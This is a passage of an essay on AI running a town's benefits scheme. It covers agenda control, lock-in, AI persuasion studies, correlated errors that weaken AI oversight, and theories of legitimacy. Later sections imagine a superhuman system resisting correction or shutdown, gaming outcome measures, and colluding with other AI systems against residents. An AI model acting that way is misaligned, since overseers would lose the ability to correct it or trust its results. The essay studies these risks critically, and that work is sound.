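The company likes C best, then B, then A, and likes the current scheme least. It first proposes A, which beats the current scheme with the votes of Ben and Chloe. It then proposes B, which beats A with the votes of Ana and Ben. Finally it proposes C, which beats B with the votes of Ana and Chloe. Each package won a fair majority, but the council ends up with C, which all three members like less than the scheme they started with.

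Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out what the theorem requires. The policy must have at least two dimensions, such as spending on rent and spending on childcare, and every option must lose to at least one other, which is almost always true when there are two or more dimensions. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as it likes in any order. The voters must judge each proposal as if it were the last and be willing to vote for even a tiny improvement. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that the result needs only weak assumptions about voters' preferences.

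Human agenda setters rarely know enough to do this, but a designer that holds detailed records on every household and has read every council debate may know much more. Feld and colleagues found a different obstacle. When voters' views are spread fairly evenly around a center, moving policy far from it can take an impractical number of votes, on proposals that swing widely from one side to the other. A council might grow suspicious well before the last vote.

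It may seem that the members could protect themselves by thinking ahead. Ali and colleagues show that this depends on the rules:

| Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Members judge each package as it comes | C |
| Members think ahead, and the company must announce all its proposals in advance | B |
| Members think ahead, and the company chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote | C |
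| The final vote must be between the surviving package and the current scheme | A |

The third row is surprising because, with three rounds of voting, Ana supports A in the first round even though she likes it least. She can see that if the council rejects A, the company can still get B in the remaining two rounds, while if the council accepts A, the company will get C, which she and Chloe both prefer to B. They can't agree to reject everything, because in the last round the company could offer A, and Chloe would want to accept it.

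Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter can do this in a wide range of cases, including any in which voters are dividing money and nobody has a veto. When they divide it by simple majority rule, three rounds are enough. But the result depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agenda setter has much less power when voters can always reopen the question. A company that insists on settling everything by December 31 may therefore be doing so for its own benefit.

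Judging from the last row, an easy protection would be to include the original scheme in the final vote. Only A can beat it, so the company has to settle for A. A guarantee that any household may keep its old payment would also help, because each household could then refuse a change that left it worse off.

### One owner behind several names

Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Match.com, so a person who leaves Tinder for one of the others is still using a Match Group service. Similarly, a town might choose among three benefits schemes with different names and later discover that one company owns them all, or that all three rely on the same AI model. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) lists this kind of shared dependence among the risks that current AI rules do little to address, and recommends that governments buy from a wider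 range of suppliers.

Switching can be hard even when a real rival exists. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, points out that people spend months correcting an AI system and teaching it about themselves, but can't take any of this to a competitor. A household that had spent a year explaining a complicated disability to the company's system would have to start again with another one.

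The designer of a system may also control the body that hears complaints about it. Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts, and according to Stanger the company eventually provided more than $200 million for it. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company and have often gone against it. But in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the Board. Stanger concludes that a company can always narrow the remit of an overseer it set up, or close it down.

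The Board still helped the people whose posts it restored. An appeals panel that the benefits company set up might also help the mother if the scheme's file left out her third child, but it could not stop the company from changing how much a third child counts. The company could also use the panel's record of fair rulings to argue that the town didn't need an independent panel.

### Changing what people want or believe

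If people no longer want the alternatives, the designer doesn't need to worsen or own them. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that people form because of what they can or can't have. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived.

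Satisfaction surveys are therefore weak evidence about an arrangement that people can't leave. After five years on the scheme, the mother may sincerely say that sudden changes in her payment don't bother her. But it would be arrogant to dismiss everything people say about their own lives because they have adapted. People who become disabled often report that their lives are good, and they are usually in the best position to know. One way to test these reports is to make the alternative available and see whether people's answers change. If residents stay content after trying the old scheme for three months at no risk, the town should believe them.

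An AI system might also talk people out of an alternative. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,406 people. Some had a single conversation with an AI assistant that openly argued against their views on a universal basic income, while the others talked with it about an unrelated topic. The arguments moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 64th percentile of opinion. In the main experiment, an assistant worked arguments about basic income into people's ordinary conversations with it for eight weeks. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked a topic that comes up easily and had tried hard to get the arguments across.

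Other experiments confirm that open persuasion can work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both people's actions and their opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

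These results suggest that the town should worry more about how the company's assistant answers when the mother asks, "Should I go back to the old scheme?" than about hints it might drop over months. Her question opens a conversation about a single issue just before she decides. The experiments were about politics, though, and most people know more about their own rent than about basic income. It would be hard to mislead her about what she gets now, but easier to mislead her about how long a switch takes or how the old office treats people, because she can't check either until she has switched. The town should answer those questions itself, and the contract should require the company's assistant to refer them to the town.

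### If nobody needs people's work

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose their bargaining power without anyone deliberately weakening their alternatives. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do that work, institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied, even if every AI system obeys orders.

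Clark, Golder and Golder's model makes the argument more precise. If AI does a citizen's job and revenue from AI funds the state, the government loses almost nothing when she leaves. Citizens might then be legally free to leave without their exit affecting the government, so exit would not meet Taylor's condition that it must hurt those who abuse their power.

Many people propose a universal basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that economic and political elites will have no incentive to support one once production and military strength no longer depend on the population. A few AI companies might also be able to cut off whole countries from systems they rely on, much as workers can now go on strike. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think citizens' leverage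 is already weakening, and that this doesn't require AI to replace human labor completely.

One good objection is that retired people don't work, yet democracies pay them large pensions, partly because they vote. The reply is that voting rights grew up in societies whose rulers needed ordinary people, and might not outlast that need. Oil-rich states are an obvious test, because their governments can live on oil money and don't depend much on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth went with less democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil had caused this. Neither study settles the question, partly because oil replaces only taxes, whereas AI might also replace workers and soldiers.

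AI could also strengthen people's position. It can help a tenants' association find a pattern in 300 payment letters, or write an appeal for someone who couldn't have written one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that making thinking and organizing easier may make new kinds of institutions possible. But the same tools can send an agency a million well-written submissions, and officials then can't tell which come from people who care.

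No single developer currently controls the supply of AI. The congressional investigation of Chinese models found that businesses can already download cheap models that are nearly as good as the leading American ones. Stanger describes laptops, due on sale in the fall of 2026, that can locally run a model close to the level of the best ones. If a leading company doubled its price, the town could run a downloaded model instead, since a benefits scheme probably doesn't need the newest one.

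This is real protection, but it may not last. Developers could stop publishing new models, and if progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a bigger gap in ability. More importantly, this protection answers only part of Carvalho's argument. Carvalho notes that the danger from concentrated markets depends on how easily rivals can catch up, but the loss of people's bargaining power does not. AI companies compete to serve whoever pays them. Ten rival companies would give the council plenty of choice, but if all ten were bidding to cut the cost of benefits, their competition would do little for the mother.

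### Which remedies hold up

A guaranteed minimum payment is the most direct protection against a worsening fallback. It works if the party that gains from a bad fallback can't reduce the payment, as in Oregon, where the state rather than school officials set the safety net. But money helps only people who can spend it. If the merchant won't serve Basu's worker, a cash grant won't get him back to 10. A law requiring the merchant to serve everyone would. Many American cities and states similarly forbid landlords from turning tenants away because they pay with a housing voucher. The town could forbid landlords from asking which benefits scheme a tenant uses.

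Carvalho's objection also applies here, since people who have lost their bargaining power may be unable to defend a guarantee. That is a reason to adopt the guarantee early and make it hard to repeal, though even then it would not protect anyone from a government strong enough to ignore its own laws.

A public alternative would give people somewhere to go that the designer doesn't own. Stanger proposes that public libraries and other civic institutions run small AI systems for their communities. Each system would have limited computing power and would shut down after a few years unless a local board renewed it. Starting with 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or roughly $10 million each. A national network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. Because universities depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits,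 Stanger doesn't want them to run the network. Libraries could easily become dependent too if they rented their models from those companies, but running downloaded models on their own machines would reduce that risk.

The town already has another way to handle benefits, using its forty pages of old rules and the caseworkers who can apply them. It is slower and worked less well in the pilot, but residents can read the rules, and the company can't switch them off.

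Splitting up a company that owns everything rules out the simplest abuses, but separate ownership isn't enough. The merchant in Basu's model is independent, yet he obeys the landlord because he depends on his business. The same could happen to an appeals firm that earned 70% of its income from the company, whoever held its shares. A reviewer should ask how much of each body's income, staff and data comes from the designer. It would be safer for the town to charge the company a fixed fee for appeals, then choose and pay the appeals firm itself.

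### An AI adviser from a rival developer

If no human can follow the scheme, perhaps another AI system can. A resident could give her payment letter to an AI adviser from a competing developer and ask whether she should appeal. The competitor has no reason to hide the company's mistakes, but it might exaggerate them if it hoped to win the contract. The town should therefore bar the competitor from bidding and pay it the same whatever advice its system gives.

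An adviser with honest motives may still make the same mistakes as the scheme. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers.

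*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found the same trend. It also found that language models grading other models' answers favored models that made mistakes similar to their own. An AI adviser might therefore be most confident in a scheme when it and the model it is assessing are both wrong.

Suppose the scheme underpays 100 households out of every 1,000. If the adviser misses 20% of these cases, 20 households get no warning. If it makes many of the same errors as the scheme and misses 60%, 60 get none. Even then, it warns 40 households that would otherwise not have known they were underpaid. It becomes harmful if people take the lack of a warning as proof that their payment is right.

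The tests used exam questions and résumés, not benefits, so nobody knows which of these rates is closer to what the town would see. The council could find out by creating fictional households, introducing errors such as a missing child or the wrong rent, and counting how many the adviser catches. This works only for errors that somebody can recognize. The weight the scheme gives to a third child has no right answer to test against, so the adviser can only offer another opinion that the mother can't check.

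She also needs to know whom the adviser works for. Stanger notes that an AI agent can run on its owner's computer and still follow permissions that its maker wrote and can change. The town could avoid this by choosing a published model, keeping its own copy, and letting a residents' group write the model's instructions.

### Auditing the town's safeguards

An audit of the town's scheme should find out who can stop each safeguard from working, whatever name is on the door. It might turn up something like this:

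| Function | What to ask | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the fallback | Who can cut the old payment or close the office? | The council, but the office's software belongs to the company |
| Hearing appeals | Who pays the reviewers, renews their contracts and writes their rules? | An outside firm whose largest client is the company |
| Keeping records | Who can change or delete a household's payment history? | The company, which holds the only full copy |
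| Restoring the old system | Who could restart it tomorrow without asking permission? | The caseworkers, if the company sends them the files |

On paper, the council, an outside firm and the caseworkers each control something. In practice the company can interfere with all of it.

The auditor should also record what households received before the company arrived, adjusted for inflation. Otherwise the auditor will compare the company's offer with the current fallback, and an offer of 5 will look generous because the company has pushed the fallback down to 4.

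A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose a household has three safeguards (the fallback, the appeal and the restoration of the old system), and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8% of cases. If one party controls all three, it can make them fail at the same time, and the figure may be as high as 20%. If it controls two of them and the third is independent, the figure may reach 4%. Among 1,000 households that need protection, that is the difference between 8, 40 and 200 with nothing to protect them.

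Separate control doesn't guarantee the lowest figure, because safeguards in different hands can still depend on the same thing, as all three in the town depend on the household records. Suppose that for 5% of households the records are so wrong or incomplete that all three safeguards fail, and that the rest of each safeguard's 20% failure rate comes from unrelated causes. All three then fail together for about 5.4% of households, although bad records cause only a quarter of each safeguard's failures.

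These numbers are invented, but they help to decide what to fix first. If the town halved the unrelated failures of all three safeguards by hiring better reviewers and training more caseworkers, about 50 households would still have no protection. If it fixed only the records, about 4 households would have no protection. The town could start by giving every household a copy of its file and storing a second full copy, updated every night, on a server the company can't reach.

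## Whether these rights make rule by a superhuman system legitimate

Suppose the town fixes all of this. An outside server stores the records, the company has no hold over the appeals firm, and the old benefits scheme stays open to anyone who wants it. For ten years, no family loses its home because of the new scheme. The AI system behind it improves until it is better than any human at running a town, and the council puts it in charge of taxes, school places and planning as well. Nobody can follow its reasoning. The residents are doing well, but it doesn't follow that the system has a right to make these decisions or that the residents have a duty to obey them.

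Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes three requirements for power: good ends, proper limits on how the powerful use it, and a right to hold it. Ten good years show only that the ends were good. Lazar argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator, though some philosophers think that using power wisely is enough.

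The main tests of legitimacy require citizens to be able to judge different things, so rights of exit, appeal and reversal meet some tests better than others.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

John Rawls's demand for a justification that all citizens can follow is known as *public reason*. He thought political power was legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Neither leaving the scheme nor reversing the payment supplies such a justification. If the mother goes back to the old scheme, she escapes the $480 payment, but nobody has justified it to her. An appeal may produce a reason, but it may not be the real reason for the decision.

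Lazar proposes a *publicity requirement*, under which reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. In his example, a town deputizes 100 special constables to fine people for littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, she cannot find out whether he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority over her.

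To meet the publicity requirement, the town would have to show which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar households alike, and who authorized it. It wouldn't have to explain every decision or the model's inner workings. Tests and records could establish some of this even for an incomprehensible system. But Lazar also wants citizens to have some access to the reasons behind what others do in their name. A person who makes every decision by horoscope, and does well by luck, is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. A town that did whatever its system recommended would be much like the person following horoscopes. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) finds it very hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet even the publicity requirement.

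The council might try to justify its choice of system instead of the system's decisions. It could argue that an independent trial found that fewer families fell behind on rent, that nobody may receive less than under the old rules, that anyone may leave, and that the council must vote again in two years. Any resident could follow this argument. Exit and reversal do help to satisfy public reason here, because they are among the reasons for adopting the system. The argument works for a benefits scheme whose results the town can check. It is much weaker for planning or schools, where residents disagree about what counts as a good result, and it would be a poor argument for letting the system decide who may vote.

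### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's test seems more promising for a system that nobody understands. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, that authority must help people act on reasons they already have, is known as the *service conception*. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three conditions. Suppose the system tells the mother to take a particular training course:

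- **Normal justification:** she would act better on the reasons she already has by following the system's directions than by not following them.
- **Independence:** on this matter, it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself. That may be true of a training course, but probably not of whom to marry.
- **Dependence:** the system reached its directive by trying to weigh the reasons that apply to her.

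None of these conditions mentions understanding how the system works. Exit can help test the first, because people who have left can be compared with those who stayed. If similar households do better with the system's advice than without it, the mother has evidence that following it serves her. The dependence condition is harder to check. If the system chose the course because the provider paid the company a commission, it would fail this condition even if the course did her good. Neither her results nor a right to leave would reveal why the system chose it.

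It is also unclear whether she has to know that the conditions hold. Kirby quotes Raz as writing in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Elsewhere Raz defends governments' authority over people who could never accept the justification for it, such as Nazis and religious extremists. Kirby argues that Raz can't hold both views.

If legitimacy must be knowable and nobody can assess a superhuman system, the system has no authority over anyone, however good its directives are. If legitimacy need not be knowable, the system might have authority without anyone being able to tell, which doesn't help a resident decide whether to obey. Raz allows people to rely on what others tell them, so the mother would not have to assess the system herself, but somebody would.

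Rondel (2012) raises a different objection in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, arguing that the soundness of decisions can't fully explain democratic authority. If that is right, an elected council has some claim to obedience that a cleverer system lacks, even when the system would make better decisions.

### The master who never interferes

Philip Pettit's test, which comes from a republican tradition dating back to ancient Rome, is about control. Its benevolent master is a slaveholder who chooses not to interfere with his slave. The slave does as he likes, but only with the master's permission. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, adds that the slave will probably adjust his behavior to suit the master anyway, so the master controls him without interfering.

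*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives a more exact account. One agent *interferes* with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent *dominates* a person if it can interfere more or less at will in her basic liberties, such as speaking her mind, moving house or managing her own affairs. An employer who could fire her for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes.

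One person can also interfere with another without dominating him. In an example from Simpson (2017), *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only after a day's notice. If he asks for the key and she keeps it for that day, she interferes on his terms. If she instead kept it on her own initiative, out of concern for his health, she would dominate him even though she meant well.

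Critics object that if the mere ability to interfere with someone counts as domination, domination is far too common. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, and a gentle giant could overpower almost anyone he meets. One response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that domination depends on whether someone could interfere without facing penalties. The law makes it risky for a nurse to harm a patient, and a town can fine a company, but it isn't clear what penalty would restrain a system that could outwit the people imposing it.

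Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens, and exit, appeal and reversal affect these powers differently. *Corralling* power is the power to keep people in. A right to leave removes it, and people can use that right without understanding the system. *Discriminatory* power is the power to treat one person worse than others in the same position. Appeals, general rules and independent courts can restrain it, but someone must be able to tell which cases are alike. The town could check that identical households receive identical sums, but it would struggle to show that the differences between the household on $480 and its neighbor on $610 justify the gap.

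*Discretionary* power is a ruler's power to impose any general rules it likes on everybody. The right to leave doesn't remove this power, since those who stay still live under whatever rules the system chooses. Pettit would control it through elections and contestation in the courts, the media and the streets. Reversal is part of this control if the people can use it, but they have to recognize which rules deserve a challenge.

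A well-controlled state should pass what Pettit calls the *tough-luck test*. If it decides to build a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think that this was just bad luck and not the result of officials' hostility to her. The mother can't easily get such a reason, because a careless or hostile process might have produced $480 just as a fair one might, and nobody knows enough about the payment to say which did. An audit could rule out some kinds of bias, but it can't establish that a fair weighing of her needs would have produced the same figure.

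### Whether feeling inferior is the real complaint

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the basic complaint is about *subordination*, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy, rather than domination. Pettit says that someone can be dominated without knowing it, but is subordinated only if the people involved register the difference in power through what they do or feel. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora, so he dominates her until the law changes. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, however, Torvald could end her subordination by being entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretting his power.

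Exit counts for more on Kolodny's view, which holds that an inequality of power is less objectionable if the weaker party can easily escape it. An easy and reliable way back to the old scheme would therefore directly weaken the residents' complaint. Kolodny also holds that only another human being can subordinate someone, so a superhuman system could not do so itself, though the people who own or direct it could. This fits the idea that inferiority is a relation between people, but it leaves out much of what is worrying about such a system. If its owners disappeared and it went on setting everyone's taxes, nobody would be subordinating the residents, but they would have no more control than before.

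### Whether the people would become the new master

Pettit's solution depends on the people being strong enough to check the state. Simpson objects that they would also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Suppose three masters could overpower a slave, but only if at least two of them acted together. Even if all three are kind and have no wish to, the slave still depends on their goodwill, as he would with one kind master. Simpson argues that citizens are in the same position. If they can act together to resist a government, they can also act together against a neighbor, and if they can't, the government dominates them all.

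Pettit replies that groups differ in what they can do. A town council can make new plans for whatever comes up, while lifeguards on a beach may have plans only for particular emergencies. He compares the people to the lifeguards, because elections, courts and lawful protest give them ready plans for checking the government but not for persecuting a particular person. Drivers likewise cooperate to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't enable them to cooperate in attacking cyclists.

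This answers the claim that domination is inescapable, but some groups have a ready plan for mistreating people. Pettit's example is a café full of racists who each know that the others would back them if they told someone to leave. So individuals still need rights that a majority can't easily remove.

The reply also creates a difficulty for government by a superhuman system. A group that relies on plans prepared in advance acts only when it recognizes a situation that calls for one. Lifeguards who can't tell waving from drowning won't know when to attempt a rescue, however well they have rehearsed it. If residents can't tell when the system is abusing its power, they may not use their rights to vote, appeal and protest when they most need them.

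### Where several checks fail together

Rost's six requirements draw on all three theories. Before applying them to a superhuman system, Rost tries them on institutions that already exist.

| Requirement | Existing example | How it works today | What a superhuman system would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend | Wisconsin's courts may consult it, with warnings, but must not let it determine a sentence | Citizens could not assess the reasons even if they saw them |
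| Accountability | Central banks | Legislators set mandates, question officials and help choose new ones | Overseers could not judge the answers |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | Roman dictators | A six-month limit and pressure from other Romans | The system could resist |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Courts, governments and the European Parliament can challenge it | People might keep the right to override it but lose the practical ability |
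| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest level that can cope) | National parliaments' review of EU proposals | Enough objections force the Commission to reconsider, but not to withdraw | Better performance would justify an ever wider mandate |
| Resilience | Financial regulation since 2008 | Extra layers of supervision, though with limited powers | One failure could affect everything the system runs |

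No existing institution secures these rights perfectly. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to an EU proposal on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments didn't support it, not because the parliaments were right. COMPAS is opaque only because its developer keeps it secret, but the Wisconsin court could not get it disclosed.

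Rost then considers a superhuman system that is subject to human override and regular votes on whether to keep it. The system at least tries to do its job, so its remaining problems don't come from bad intentions. Three checks fail together because citizens can't evaluate the system. They would need to judge its reasons for it to be legitimate, its performance to hold it accountable, and its decisions to contest them. If a central bank explains itself badly, a committee can still ask it tough questions and then replace its governor. One check can't make up for another in this way when nobody can evaluate the system.

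The limits on the system's mandate would also tend to weaken. The council might vote to give it another task each year because it did the last one so well. In an emergency the system might act outside its mandate, and the council would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. Since housing affects schools and schools affect traffic, the system could nearly always argue that a related policy area was part of its job. Even if each step were democratic and sensible, the council might have nothing left to decide after twenty years.

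An obvious objection is that Rost has fixed the result in advance, because the six requirements come largely from democratic and republican theory and the imagined system by definition exceeds human understanding. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged one would not. Rost also accepts that the framework has democratic commitments, and asks whether each failure reveals a fault in the system or a limit of the theory.

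The answer about existing institutions is less convincing than it looks, because it shows that the framework can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any incomprehensible system could ever pass. The verdict on legitimacy follows almost directly from the definition. Rost treats failure on any one requirement as enough to reject a proposal, while conceding that existing institutions don't fully meet all six. The finding that three checks depend on one ability is more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to accept that standard. Rost also says that the verdict on legitimacy would change substantially if interpretability research made the system's reasoning accessible.

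### A system that must choose to accept correction

Every right to reverse a system's decision depends on the system letting people reverse it. A Roman dictator could have refused to step down. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, but the people around him expected this and could punish him for refusing. A system far more capable than everyone around it might have no such reason to comply.

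Rost considers three ways to make sure it would:

- **It wants to accept correction.** People would then have to make it want the right things, which is the problem they were trying to guard against.
- **Its design makes resistance impossible, however capable it is.** Researchers are working on this, but nobody has shown how to do it for a system that capable.
- **It isn't capable enough to resist.** In that case it isn't the system the council thought it was getting.

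Rost adds that a system might conclude for itself that accepting correction helps it govern well, because people would trust it more. Reaching that conclusion may just be another way of wanting to accept correction.

Pettit's theory distinguishes a system that accepts correction because it wants to from one that has to. The first is another benevolent master, because even if it keeps its word forever, people remain free only as long as it chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit makes an exception for internal restraints that, like a deep-seated neurosis, leave a person unable to act in a certain way. A system might qualify if its design made it unable to resist correction, but not just for having excellent values. Most people would still much rather live under a system with excellent values than one with bad values. Good values and outside control are worth pursuing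 together, but good values don't give people an enforceable right to reversal.

### Doctors, central banks and courts

People already accept decisions they don't understand. Few could say why a central bank raised interest rates, why a surgeon preferred one operation to another, or why an appeal court interpreted a statute as it did. If those decisions are legitimate, it seems unfair to demand more of a system with a better record.

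Lazar discusses a patient who chooses a treatment that doctors can't explain over one they can, because it works better. The choice is reasonable because researchers can test the treatment in randomized trials, and because patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors and share their goal of recovery. Many uses of AI to govern people lack these features. When a judge jails a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. The benefits scheme falls between these cases. An independent trial could measure how many families fall behind on rent, but the company may want to keep its contract even when another scheme would serve the families better.

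A patient can also turn down a doctor's advice, whereas central banks and courts make decisions that bind people, so they are a better comparison for rule by a superhuman system. Most people can't follow their reasoning, but some outsiders can. Legislators employ economists who understand monetary policy, and a diligent reader can work through a 200-page judgment. The public relies on such people to object when something goes wrong. With a superhuman system, there might be no human who could do this. Software checked the Riemann proof, but only because experts had already settled what the proof had to establish.

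Defenders of the system could answer that nobody needs to follow its reasoning if everybody can see the results. Rost calls this the strongest case for government by AI. It works best where the public has agreed on a measure that the system can't easily influence, roughly as an inflation target helps people judge a central bank. Rost sees two problems with extending the argument beyond such cases. When a system changes a whole town, it is hard to know what would have happened without it. The system may also understand the measures better than anyone checking them. If it reduced missed rent by gradually encouraging poorer families to move away, the figures would improve, and the council might need the system's help to find out why.

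Good results can also make people less willing to use the control they have. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority rests on conditional permission from a community of relative equals. Once people regard a judgment as superintelligent, that permission becomes unconditional in practice, "for who is qualified to resist". The council might still hold its vote every two years, but a member who wanted to vote no would have little to say against a system that had been right every time she could check.

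Several competing systems might restore some control. Rost suggests that systems with different goals could check one another, which would improve resilience and perhaps reduce domination. Republican theorists have long recommended similarly dividing government power so that no branch can act alone. Residents might benefit when one system exposed another's mistake, even if they couldn't evaluate any of the systems themselves. This wouldn't work if the systems shared the same blind spots, as rival advisers often do.

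As with Simpson's three masters, a resident whom no system could harm without another's help would be safer than under one system alone, but her safety would still depend on the systems not cooperating against her. Pettit's reply about the people relied on citizens having no ready plan for such cooperation. AI systems that can exchange messages in seconds could make one much faster than a crowd of citizens could. To keep control, people would have to decide which systems may communicate, be able to replace any one of them, and settle disagreements between them. Settling disagreements is the hardest, because a human judge may have little basis for deciding between two systems when no human understands the matter in dispute.

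### What people recognize as rightful

So far, legitimacy has meant whether power is actually justified. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word as sociologists do, to mean whether the people under a power believe it is rightful. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy in this sense. Social media companies, for example, gave people new ways to speak and organize, but many users still asked why a few firms should set the rules.

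Abiri argues that people accept power more readily when they can get "a credible second look" at its decisions. Anyone affected by a decision should be able to challenge it easily, have an impartial body reconsider it by a set deadline, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The explanation need not cover how the system reached the decision. Where that can't be explained, the authorities can publish stable principles on what the system is for and what it won't do, and give their reasons in short letters when a decision has serious consequences. This supports contestability, since people seem to want a fair hearing at least as much as an account of the model.

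But people can also come to accept power that they shouldn't. Abiri cites a study in China in which giving policies a legal form, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see them as more legitimate, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. A superhuman system could presumably run very convincing hearings. Abiri therefore warns against appeals that are only for show. On Abiri's account, the company must not decide which cases the reviewers may hear, the reviewers must have a guaranteed right to see the record, and their rulings must be able to change the rules as well as individual results.

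Even a genuine review of a decision doesn't settle why this system should be making the decisions at all. Abiri thinks the answer has to come from rules that the public writes and renews through institutions it already recognizes. In the town, the council could hold hearings and then pass an ordinance stating the scheme's purpose, what it may never consider, and when its authority expires. The mother still wouldn't know why she receives $480, but she would know who had allowed the system to decide, for how long, and whom to vote out if she wanted that to stop.
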